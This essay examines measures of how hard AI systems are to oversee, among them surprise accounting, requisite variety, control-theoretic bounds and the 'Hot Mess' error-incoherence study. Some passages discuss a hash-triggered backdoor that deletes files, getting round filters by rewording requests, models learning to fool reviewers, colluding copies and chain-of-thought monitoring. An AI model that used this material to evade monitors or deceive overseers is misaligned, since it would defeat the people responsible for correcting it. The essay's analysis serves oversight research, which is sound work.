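ARC thinks proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, its 2024 response to the work of Gross and colleagues, ARC argues that a lack of structure is usually very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, though mathematicians expect it to be true. ARC would accept explanations that assume there is no structure until someone points some out. Its explanation of the largest-number model gives estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do, but the estimates are not guaranteed.

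ARC scores such explanations by adding the surprise of the coincidences they rely on to the surprise that remains once someone has the explanation, both measured in bits. In ARC's example, a circuit of logic gates has eight true-or-false inputs, and its output is true in all 256 cases. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, which is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an "or" adds 1 bit to the explanation but reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits, because an "or" gate outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Also noticing that the lower half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the upper half brings the explanation to 23 bits, including the bit for the last gate. No surprise then remains, since either a statement or its opposite must be true.

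The score resembles a two-part code and has a similar weakness. Counting 1 bit for the choice between "and" and "or" gates assumes that they were equally likely, and a different assumption would change the total. Such choices matter because the total is only 23 bits.

ARC used this method to explain, in about 40 bits, a ten-weight network that finds the second-largest number in its input. ARC compares that figure with the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and regards a network as fully understood when the two match. The explanation went through the network's behaviour region by region. ARC would not accept this approach for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon be far longer than the weights.

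Description length can also help researchers choose which features to use when explaining a network. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which describes the signals in one layer using as few active features as possible. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats the features as a code for sending those signals to another person and argues that the total message should be short. Using fewer active features can make the message longer, since naming three features out of 1,024 takes 30 bits, while naming one out of a trillion takes about 40. In a test on handwritten digits, the paper reports more intuitive results from minimising the length directly. It also requires that a person can interpret each feature separately, because the shortest code could otherwise be as unreadable as a zip file.

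### Short programs that are hard to predict

Description length doesn't measure how hard a system is to predict, because some short programs are hard to predict. Rule 110 is one example. It updates a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, all at the same time. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. The rule takes 8 bits to specify, one for each combination of values that a cell and its two neighbours can have.

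Under Rule 110, a row with a single 1 turns into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Over many steps the rule produces a mixture of regular stripes and irregular shapes. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation with a suitable starting row, so no general procedure can determine whether a given pattern will ever appear. The only known method that always works for finding the row after a million steps is, in essence, to compute the steps.

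Charles Bennett proposed a measure of this kind of difficulty in 1988. A string's logical depth is roughly the running time of the fastest program that outputs it, counting only programs at most a few bits longer than the shortest. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are shallow too, because their shortest description is essentially the list itself, which a program only has to print. The weights of AlphaZero are probably deep, because the short program that produces them has to play an enormous number of games. Bennett allowed a few extra bits because a slightly longer program can sometimes be much faster. ARC suggests a related approach of describing a network's structure with a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

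Depth doesn't measure how hard it is to work back from an output to an input. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into 256 bits, and changing one letter of the file changes about half of those bits. The code fits on a page or two and takes a fraction of a second to run, so its outputs are not deep. But nobody knows how to find a file with a given output except by trial and error, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

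Suppose a programmer writes an assistant that deletes the user's files if the SHA-256 hash of a request equals a certain stored number. A reviewer could read the code in a few minutes and fully understand how the trap works. They could predict the response to any given request by running the hash, and remove the trap by deleting a line. But neither reading the code nor testing it would reveal which request triggers the deletion. ARC accepts that there may be no better explanation of the hash here than to treat its output as random.

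### Long descriptions that are easy to check

A lookup table has the opposite combination. If a program answers a million yes-or-no questions from a stored list, and the answers follow no pattern, its shortest description is about a million bits long. By ARC's standard, the table is also a good enough explanation, because no shorter one exists.

Even so, a reviewer can check any entry in the table without looking at the rest. If a random sample of 1,000 entries contains no mistakes, the reviewer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of entries are wrong. A hundred reviewers can divide the table between them, and correcting one entry can't damage another. In a million-bit program whose parts interact, a mistake in one line may show up only in combination with a distant line, so reviewers can't divide the work as easily.

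Length still matters if every entry has to be right. Checking the whole table at ten seconds per entry takes about 2,800 hours. If just one entry is bad, a sample of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have. The theorem covers only what a program computes, so a procedure can still check features of its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

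The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever outputs the word "delete". To find out whether some program Q stops, we could write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then outputs "delete" if Q stops. We could then use the checker on the new program to determine whether Q stops. This would work for every Q, which contradicts Turing's result, so no such checker can exist.

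The theorem rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, though some writers use it to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system. The theorem doesn't prevent engineers from proving something about one program, especially one they designed to be easy to check. A checker may also return "don't know" for difficult cases, and a developer can then refuse to release anything that doesn't pass. A network that processes a limited set of inputs in a fixed number of steps always stops, so someone could in principle try every input, as Gross and colleagues did.

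The theorem doesn't depend on a program's length. A program of a few lines can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop when it finds one. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop. But a program that only looks up its answer in a table with a million entries always gives the answer and stops.

### Which jobs could it predict?

Description length has the best chance of predicting how hard a system is to understand, if evaluators measure the length of an explanation people can use. They could set a target, such as matching 90 per cent of a system's outputs, and compare the shortest explanations they find that reach it for different systems. Each length would be only an upper limit, because another researcher might find a shorter explanation, so evaluators would need to put similar effort into searching for each system's explanation. None of the experiments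 above timed people as they learned or used an explanation. Whether someone learns a 1,000-bit explanation faster than a 2,000-bit one may depend on what they already know.

To assess how hard a system is to predict, an evaluator would also need to know how long the explanation takes to apply and whether the overseer wants the answer for one input or for all of them. The explanation's length determines how long a complete check takes if its parts are independent, but an evaluator can't tell from the length whether they are.

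How hard a system is to correct depends more on the length of the change than on the length of the system. Changing one bit can repair an entry in the million-bit table. The earlier measurements of how long a program must be to adapt a language model cover the length of the change, but not the work of finding the right one.

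## The case for the environment: variety, interaction and feedback

One shop uses a language model to answer questions about its opening hours, and another gives the same model an email account, a web browser and the company credit card. Both systems have the same weights and turn text into text in the same way, so every measure discussed so far gives the same result for both. Most people would still expect the second system to be much harder to oversee.

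The model in the second shop meets a greater variety of situations than the model in the first, and its actions affect what it meets next, since an email can bring a reply. Researchers have an exact theory of variety but know much less about this kind of feedback.

Variety is the number of states or disturbances that someone can tell apart, or the logarithm of that number in bits. The theory of variety comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, stated its best-known result, the law of requisite variety, in the 1950s. His paper *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, reprinted in 1991, applies the law to complex systems.

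### Eight disturbances and two responses

Ashby presented the law as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player picks a row, which represents a disturbance. The other player, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column, which represents a response. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet, and the regulator tries to keep it the same whatever the first player does.

For example, the wind pushes a dial up from zero by one to eight notches, and an operator can push it back. The table shows how far the operator can narrow the range of final positions with different sets of responses.

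| Notches the operator can push back | Responses | Final positions | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 8 | 8 |
| 0 or 1 | 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 |
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 4 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 0 to 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

With two responses, no strategy leaves fewer than four outcomes. If the operator always gives the same response, eight different pushes leave the dial in eight different places. A given final position can therefore come from at most one push per response, or two pushes in all. Eight pushes must then lead to at least 8/2 = 4 positions. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. In bits, this becomes

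variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

which for the dial is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

The second and third rows have the same variety, but the dial can end up seven notches from zero in one and only four in the other. The law limits how many outcomes remain but not how bad they are, which is what matters to most overseers.

### Two classes of disturbance

The counting argument assumes that different disturbances give different outcomes whenever the response is the same. This assumption is often false in real oversight. Suppose an AI agent makes eight kinds of request, four harmless and four dangerous, and the overseer can approve or block each one.

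| Requests | Approve | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds 1 to 4 | Fine | Useful work lost |
| Kinds 5 to 8 | Harm | Fine |

The overseer can get "fine" every time with only two responses, because the eight kinds fall into two classes and only the class matters. Ashby covered such cases by subtracting log k from the minimum when each outcome appears up to k times in a column. Here k is 4, so the minimum is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 bits, which means a single outcome.

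The overseer still has to put each request in the right class, which may be the hard part. In the earlier example of the file-deleting assistant, the dangerous requests are the ones with a certain SHA-256 hash. Two responses are enough in that case, but only someone who computes the hash knows which one to use.

Sometimes a passive barrier can block disturbances without any response from the overseer. Ashby's example was a tortoise's shell, which reduces the effects of many different bites and blows to almost nothing. A sandbox with no network connection does the same to an AI agent's attempts to contact the outside world. It reduces the variety that reaches the things people care about, which leaves the overseer less to do, without changing the agent.

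Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". On this view, people who treat it as an empirical truth overlook many cases that contradict it, and may miss good ways to design a controller. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he regarded the law as a statement about possible arrangements of a table, which no experiment could overturn. Experiments can establish whether a real system's table meets the law's assumption. Anyone who uses the law to argue that an AI system is too complex to oversee first has to show that the system's table meets that assumption, and the two-class example shows how easily it may not.

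### The law in terms of entropy

Counting disturbances ignores how often each one occurs, but entropy takes this into account. It is the average number of bits needed to record which disturbance occurred. Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits. If one of them occurs 93 per cent of the time and the other seven 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.56 bits. Entropy is therefore a more realistic measure of the overseer's routine work than a count, but the seven rare disturbances may include the one the overseer fears.

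Let D stand for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome. Ashby proved, under an assumption like the one about columns, that

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

where H is entropy and H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once someone knows the disturbance. The amount in brackets is the information that the responses carry about the disturbances. If the operator of the dial reacts to each push according to a fixed rule, H(R|D) is zero and the formula matches the counting version. If the operator chooses by tossing a coin, H(R|D) equals H(R), the brackets contain zero, and the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the pushes. An overseer with a thousand possible responses gains nothing from them unless the choice depends on what the AI system is doing.

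### What the law limits

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives two versions of the law. In one, the available information limits how well anyone can select the right response. In the other, the regulator must have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. The second is easy to misread as a comparison of internal states, and some writers conclude from it that people cannot control anything more complex than themselves.

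Internal states don't appear in Ashby's table. A language model's weights hold billions of bits, but a manager who wants it to stop emailing customers can close its email account. Similarly, an overseer's brain has an enormous number of possible states, but they are of little use if the overseer sees only a red or green light. The law limits the flow of information from the disturbances, through the overseer, to whatever the overseer is trying to keep stable.

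In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter, which makes 576,000 bits a day in total. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits. Both channels are far too small for complete regulation against 10 million bits of enemy movement a day, and a cleverer general would not widen either of them.

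The same arithmetic applies to a person who supervises an agent. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the person answers one yes-or-no question a minute. The pattern of wrong actions has an entropy of about 81 bits an hour, and the answers carry at most 60. At least 21 bits of error remain every hour, counting both wrong actions that go through and right ones that the person blocks. If the chance of error is only 1 in 1,000, the entropy falls to about 11 bits and the law no longer rules out perfect oversight, though the person would still have to find any wrong actions among the 1,000.

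A slow overseer can also control a fast process by delegating. Someone who sets a thermostat to one of 16 temperatures each morning supplies 4 bits, and the thermostat adjusts for the weather the rest of the day. Ashby pointed out that if the regulator works perfectly, whoever sets its target has complete control of the outcome. The law then applies to the thermostat, and the person's channel has to carry only the target. A developer delegates in the same way by having an automated monitor review an agent's every action. Somebody then has to oversee the monitor, which is the paradox *Human-controllable AI* described.

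Some AI researchers apply the law on a larger scale. They treat the actions of a world full of advanced AI systems as the disturbances, and ask how large a correction channel people would need to protect what they value. *The Queen's Dilemma*, a post on the LessWrong forum, adds that AI systems also influence people. It argues that even perfectly aligned systems might come to restrict human agency because they take human limitations into account. For instance, an assistant that has learned that its user decides slowly and badly might leave the user fewer decisions. The outcomes would stay good while the user's channel shrank, so an evaluator who looked only at outcomes would see no problem. The post presents this as a possibility and doesn't measure how often it happens.

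### What a bit of observation is worth

How much does it help an overseer to look before acting? Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, answer with a bound that compares two kinds of control. In open-loop control, the controller acts without observing the state of the system. In closed-loop control, it observes first. The bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

where each ΔH is the amount by which control reduces the system's entropy, and I is the number of bits the controller learns about the system's state. Each bit of observation therefore adds at most one bit to what the controller could have achieved blind.

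The simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, which the overseer can leave or flip. Without looking, the overseer can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping a switch whose position is unknown leaves its position unknown. One look gives the overseer 1 bit of information, which is enough to make sure the switch ends up off. If the overseer reads the position from an indicator light that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a look gives only 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up in the wrong position 10 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

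If there is also a reset button that turns the switch off whatever its position, the overseer doesn't need to observe the switch. A backup works similarly for the overseer of an AI agent. After restoring yesterday's files, the overseer knows what state they are in without checking what the agent did to them today, but any good work the agent did on them is lost too.

A careless overseer can fall well short of this upper bound. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, consider a controller that measures how far a quantity is from its target and subtracts the reading. If the errors in the readings are as large as the quantity's own variation, the reading contains half a bit of information. A controller that subtracts the full reading gains nothing, because it replaces the original variation with an equal amount of measurement error. One that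 subtracts half the reading reduces uncertainty about the quantity by the full half bit. An overseer who reacts strongly to every alarm from an unreliable monitor makes the same mistake as the controller that subtracts the full reading.

Chaotic systems keep producing new uncertainty because small differences grow at every step. If the differences double each time, uncertainty grows by 1 bit per step. A controller whose actions alone can't reduce that uncertainty must gain at least 1 bit of information per step just to stop it growing. In a simulation, Touchette and Lloyd used small adjustments to hold a chaotic equation near a chosen value from step 50 to step 150. The instability returned as soon as they switched the controller off.

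### A small observation can still matter a lot

Ten bits of observation can sometimes improve an overseer's results by more than ten bits, because the fuller version of the theorem defines the open-loop term as the best reduction that any single blind action could achieve from any starting distribution, including ones that differ from the overseer's actual situation. Touchette and Lloyd explain that knowing the actual starting distribution is not enough to calculate this term.

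Observation can improve the result by far more bits than the overseer observes. Suppose a device holds 1,000 random bits and erases them if someone enters the right 10-bit password. An overseer who guesses has one chance in 1,024 of being right, and so removes just under 1 bit of uncertainty on average. An overseer who has learned the password removes all 1,000, so ten bits of observation improve the result by about 999 bits. The theorem still holds because its open-loop term allows for a starting distribution in which the password matches the guess, and from there a blind action also removes 1,000 bits.

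A few well-chosen bits can help an overseer more than a long log. If an intruder is using one of 1,000 accounts, about 10 bits are enough to identify the account, and closing it may end the whole attack. The bound is most informative when the available actions are weak and must match the situation closely, as with the switch.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong guide to the theorem, connects it to the question of whether anything that reliably brings about an outcome must contain a model of its environment. If a controller reduces uncertainty by more than the open-loop term allows, it must have information about the environment. An evaluator could reason in the same way about an overseer. If outcomes are no steadier with an overseer than under the best fixed policy, the evaluator has no evidence that the overseer's observations help.

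The basic theorem covers a single round of observing and acting, but oversight usually goes on for months. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports matching results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated control. It also mentions work on how the number of signalling events in a living cell limits how well the cell can control fluctuations in its molecules.

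Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control, but say that controlling a system takes more than that. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file every time has zero entropy, even though it is not under control.

### Systems that push back

Ashby's disturbances come from outside and do not respond to the regulator. The complex-systems argument starts with things that adapt to what a regulator does, such as drivers, companies and bacteria. A complex adaptive system consists of many parts that respond to one another and to their surroundings. When a city widens a road to reduce congestion, the extra space can attract new drivers until the road is as slow as before. A dose of antibiotic that is too low kills the weaker bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

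People who apply this view to AI usually give two reasons why such systems are hard to correct. The first is emergence, meaning that the whole behaves in ways nobody could easily infer from the parts, so a failure can't be traced to one faulty component. The second is feedback, meaning that the parts keep responding to each other's responses. A correction may then have no effect, have a much larger effect than intended, or move the problem elsewhere, as when a city closes one street and the traffic moves to the next.

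Feedback can defeat an overseer even when the system has very little variety. Suppose a team adjusts how cautious a chatbot is. Each month the team corrects the setting by the full amount of the error, but the complaints that reveal the error take a month to arrive. If the chatbot starts out 10 points too cautious for two months, the error in successive months is

10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10

and so on for ever. Without the delay, the same correction would have fixed the problem in one month. With the delay, a team that corrects by a quarter of the reported error gets 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1 and then smaller and smaller errors. The chatbot and the range of possible responses are the same in all three cases, so no count of variety could distinguish them.

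People who use a chatbot also adapt. Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of attempts to get dangerous instructions. If each rewording has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, a user who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding. An overseer who tested the filter only with single attempts would badly underestimate the problem.

The same argument applies to training. If a developer starts with error-prone reviewers and improves them gradually, the model may learn to fool them early on and get better at it as they improve. Proponents therefore recommend using good reviewers from the beginning, so that the model would have to change its behaviour a lot all at once to deceive them. They compare this to antibiotics, where a strong first dose leaves fewer bacteria to adapt.

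### Is the argument circular?

One objection is that "complex systems are hard to control" is partly true by definition, since, as Standish observed, people tend to call a system complex when they don't understand it. The lists of examples have a related weakness, because they consist of interventions that went wrong. They rarely include the eradication of smallpox, which succeeded even though it involved a virus, its human hosts and the politics of many countries.

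The objection is fair against the general claim but weaker against claims about particular mechanisms. An engineer can measure the delay in a feedback loop, or count the blocked users who try again, before anyone has tried to oversee the system, so the prediction in the chatbot example could turn out to be false. But nobody has a measure of feedback itself, so people who call one system more complex than another because of feedback are often relying on judgement.

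Another objection is that the standard examples describe a single attempt at control. Overseers can try again, and they can learn how the system responds from the feedback that spoiled the first attempt. The team with the chatbot would notice the regular swings within a year and could then make smaller corrections. Central banks, which face very adaptive markets, have revised their methods many times in this way.

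This is a good reply where mistakes are tolerable and the system changes more slowly than the overseer learns, but neither condition always holds. If a developer replaces a model every few months, lessons about the old one may not apply to the new one. Users who share ways round a filter can make last month's fix useless. The calculation for chaotic systems suggests a rough limit. An overseer who learns less in each round than the system changes will keep falling further behind.

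Critics also question the comparison itself. Traffic consists of drivers with aims of their own, while a neural network consists of units that multiply and add, so it may not resist correction in the way a market does. Defenders of the comparison have three answers:

- Networks already share some features of complex systems. They often learn several copies of one function, for example, so a researcher who removes one copy may see little change.
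- Groups of units inside a network could come to act as adaptive parts, much as a compulsion in a human brain can resist the person's efforts to get rid of it.
- A model in use belongs to a larger system that includes its users, other AI models and the internet.

The second answer is speculative. The third seems to me the best reasoned, since nobody doubts that people and companies adapt, but it changes what the claim is about.

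On this view, the complexity that makes an AI system hard to oversee is in the network's environment rather than in the network itself. A developer can change that environment by deciding who uses the model and what it can access.

### Many copies of one model

A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model has only one set of weights, so the parameter count and the learning coefficient are the same as for a single copy. The description is hardly longer, because stating that there are 1,000 copies adds only about 10 bits to the description of one. If those measures captured what makes oversight hard, 1,000 copies would be about as easy to oversee as one.

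Some of the work of overseeing a model stays the same however many copies are running. A researcher who explains how one copy works has explained them all, and a correction to the weights reaches every copy at once. Predicting and checking what the copies do takes more work as their number grows, because each copy works on different text and may send messages to the others. A thousand copies have 499,500 possible pairs. One copy might write a harmless-looking script that another runs with access to customer records, and a reviewer who reads each log separately could approve both.

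A small change in how the copies interact can also have a large effect. If each message prompts an average of 0.9 further messages, a single message leads to 10 in total. At 0.99 the total is 100, and above 1 the exchange can keep growing until something stops it. An evaluator could estimate this average from logs without measuring how hard the oversight was, so the measure would not be circular. But it covers only the volume of messages, and a short exchange can do more damage than a long one.

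Copies of one model may also share blind spots, which would make them less effective as overseers. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten, three reviewers with unrelated blind spots will all miss the same fault only once in 1,000 cases. Three copies with the same blind spots could all miss close to one fault in ten. A mixture of different models should catch more faults, but their different aims may also produce worse behaviour when they interact.

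### Putting a number on a domain

The simplest way to measure the complexity of a domain is to count its possible states. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions, or about 12 bits. Chess has very roughly 10⁴⁴, or nearly 150 bits, and Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, or 566 bits. Some theoretical work also ties the resources needed to oversee an AI to the number of states in its task.

Such counts are a poor measure of how hard a particular oversight task is, because the difficulty depends on what the overseer is checking. A few lines of code can check that a Go program never makes an illegal move, despite the 566 bits, but judging whether its moves are good takes a strong player or another program.

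Outside board games, the count also depends on which states the person counting treats as different. An uncompressed photograph with 12 million pixels at 24 bits each has 288 million bits of raw variety, but a guard who only wants to know whether someone is at the door needs 1 bit. Researchers have tried to address this by dividing a domain's complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whether or not an AI system acts in the domain, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the system and its task. This division helps explain why the same street can be simple for a camera that counts cars and difficult for a delivery robot. But the extrinsic part has to be measured again for every system and task, and neither part includes the overseer.

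An evaluator could instead estimate the entropy of the situations in a system's logs. The estimate is usable for routine work, but logs contain only what has already happened. If a situation never appears in 10,000 independent entries, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that it makes up less than about 3 in 10,000 cases. An agent that takes a million actions daily could still meet it about 300 times a day.

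## The case for behaviour: how long and how consistently a system acts

The argument for behavioural complexity is that an overseer has to deal with what a system does, whatever the system is made of. The overseer of a coding agent, for example, reads the files it changed and the commands it ran. If two agents with completely different networks make the same changes and run the same commands, reviewing them takes the same time. If one of them starts to produce ten times as much code, the review takes longer even though the agent's weights haven't changed.

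Behaviour is also easier to measure. A company that rents a language model over the internet can't inspect the weights, so it can't estimate the learning coefficient. It can still give the model the same task 30 times and compare the results, and do the same with a competitor's model.

### Length, diversity and unpredictability

Length is the number of steps a system takes on a task. The steps may be commands for a coding agent, or tokens for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Length matters most when one wrong step spoils the result. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an agent completes a 10-step task without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time, a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time and a 500-step task less than 1 per cent of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so they may do much better.

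Diversity is the number of behaviours an overseer can tell apart. It applies Ashby's variety to the system's own actions instead of the disturbances it meets. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of ten steps has about 10¹³ possible sequences of tool calls, or 43 bits. As with variety, the overseer can ignore differences that don't matter, such as the order in which the agent uses harmless tools.

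Unpredictability is how much the outcome varies when a system repeats the same task. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so repeated runs differ. If an agent asks for permission in 15 runs out of 30 and deletes a file without asking in the other 15, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. If it asks in 29 runs and deletes the file without asking in one, the entropy is about 0.2 bits.

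How long a system acts doesn't determine how consistently it acts. A nightly backup script may take 10,000 steps and do exactly the same thing every night, while a program that prints the result of a coin flip takes one step and nobody can predict its output. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether AI systems become less predictable as they act for longer.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

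Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran such experiments. They wanted to know whether AI models fail in the same way each time, as a system with a wrong goal might, or in a different way on each attempt. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. The researchers added up the variance and the total error over all the questions, then divided the variance by the total error to get what they call error-incoherence.

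The table applies this to a single unit test, which a model's code either passes or fails on each of 30 runs.

| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The model that passes 3 times and the one that passes 27 times have the same variance but very different error-incoherence. The variance is what matters for prediction. If an overseer knows that the code passes 90 per cent of the time and forecasts 90 per cent for every run, the average squared error is 0.09, which is the variance. Forecasting 10 per cent for the code that passes 10 per cent of the time gives the same error.

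With many tests, error-incoherence depends on how the failures are spread. Suppose one model always fails the same ten tests out of 100 and another fails each test in one run out of ten. Both have an error of 0.10, but error-incoherence is 0 per cent for the first and 90 per cent for the second. An overseer can learn the first model's ten weak points. The second model's mistakes are harder to anticipate, but running a task several times and comparing the results would expose many of them.

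Hägele and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the repair, and safety questions on subjects such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and collected at least 30 runs for nearly every question. For the multiple-choice questions, they varied the worked examples in the prompt as well as the random choices. They mainly measured error on these questions with logarithms of probabilities, but squared error gave similar results.

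### Errors in longer runs

The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task they measured. On SWE-bench, where they counted actions instead of tokens, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise. For safety questions with no fixed set of answers, they measured how much the meaning of the answers varied from run to run, and this variation generally rose with length too. In an extreme case they chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched on almost every run between two opposite answers about being disconnected.

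Models reason for longer about harder questions, so question difficulty might explain the whole pattern. To test this, the researchers split each question's runs at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, they found the same when they split the runs by number of actions. If the total error is about equal and variance makes up more of it, the variance itself must be higher, so the longer runs were also harder to predict.

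This comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. A question may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that need a long argument. The long runs would then vary more because of the question itself. An overseer can still use length as a warning sign, since that requires only a correlation, but a developer who hopes to make a model more consistent by shortening its reasoning needs to know whether length is the cause.

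Cutting a model's reasoning short might even backfire. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, a setting that allows more reasoning on every question, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to go back and correct itself.

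Averaging several answers reduced variance more reliably. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. For example, averaging six answers would reduce a variance of 0.06 to 0.01 but leave a bias² of 0.04 unchanged. An overseer can use this method for questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

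### Errors in larger models

The results for model size are less clear. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed flat or rose, though the data were noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but in Llama 3 error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than parameter count did.

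A rise in error-incoherence also doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic. Here is an invented example:

| | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Newer model | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 60% |

The newer model makes fewer errors and varies less from run to run. Its error-incoherence is more than double the older model's only because bias fell faster than variance. An overseer would find the newer model easier to predict and would have fewer faults to find.

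Hägele and colleagues add two other pieces of evidence on size and intelligence. They trained small networks, with up to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They also report an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey reflects the opinions of eleven people and is weak evidence about language models.

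### The dispute over "incoherence"

Soon after the paper appeared, the forum user RobertM criticised it in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, mainly for giving "incoherence" a technical meaning but drawing conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have very high error-incoherence, although it almost never fails and could be very good at pursuing a goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

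RobertM also read the results on size differently. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and for Gemma 3 error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. The small networks that imitated a program had a high bias because they lacked the ability to follow it, which is different from having a wrong goal. But RobertM accepted that the paper could fairly have reported that incoherence rises with the length of the task.

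One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also revised their summary, in which they now describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and call the result on length their most robust finding.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, defended the approach. He argued that if nearly all of a model's error is variance, an unintended goal that shows up in one run is unlikely to show up in the next, which is a much better situation. He also expects measured trends in the two kinds of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

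Much of this argument is about whether a future AI system would pursue a wrong goal consistently. The critics are right that the experiments don't settle this, because measuring bias always requires a known right answer, and a hidden goal doesn't provide one. Their criticism doesn't undermine the finding on length for someone overseeing present systems, though the team ran the experiments in summer 2025 on models that developers have since replaced.

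If an agent takes a dangerous action in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator who observes 30 runs has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it.

### When longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning makes answers less predictable, but it can also make them easier to check. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, either a person or another model, can read it for signs of trouble. In late 2025, OpenAI published tests of how well this works. In one type, evaluators change something in the agent's input, see whether its behaviour changes, and then check whether the monitor can infer the change from the reasoning. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the OpenAI team found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

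*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* applies these tests to a model that drafts whole blocks of text at a time. The model wrote shorter chains of thought than a comparable Gemma model, but monitors did about equally well with both, so length is not the only thing that matters for monitoring. In a separate study, OpenAI found that models have less control over what they write in their chain of thought when they reason for longer.

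However, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy reasoning makes weaker models worse at overseeing stronger ones and puts more strain on human readers. The paper counts brevity as part of legibility, and also tests whether a weaker model can take over a half-finished chain of thought and complete it successfully.

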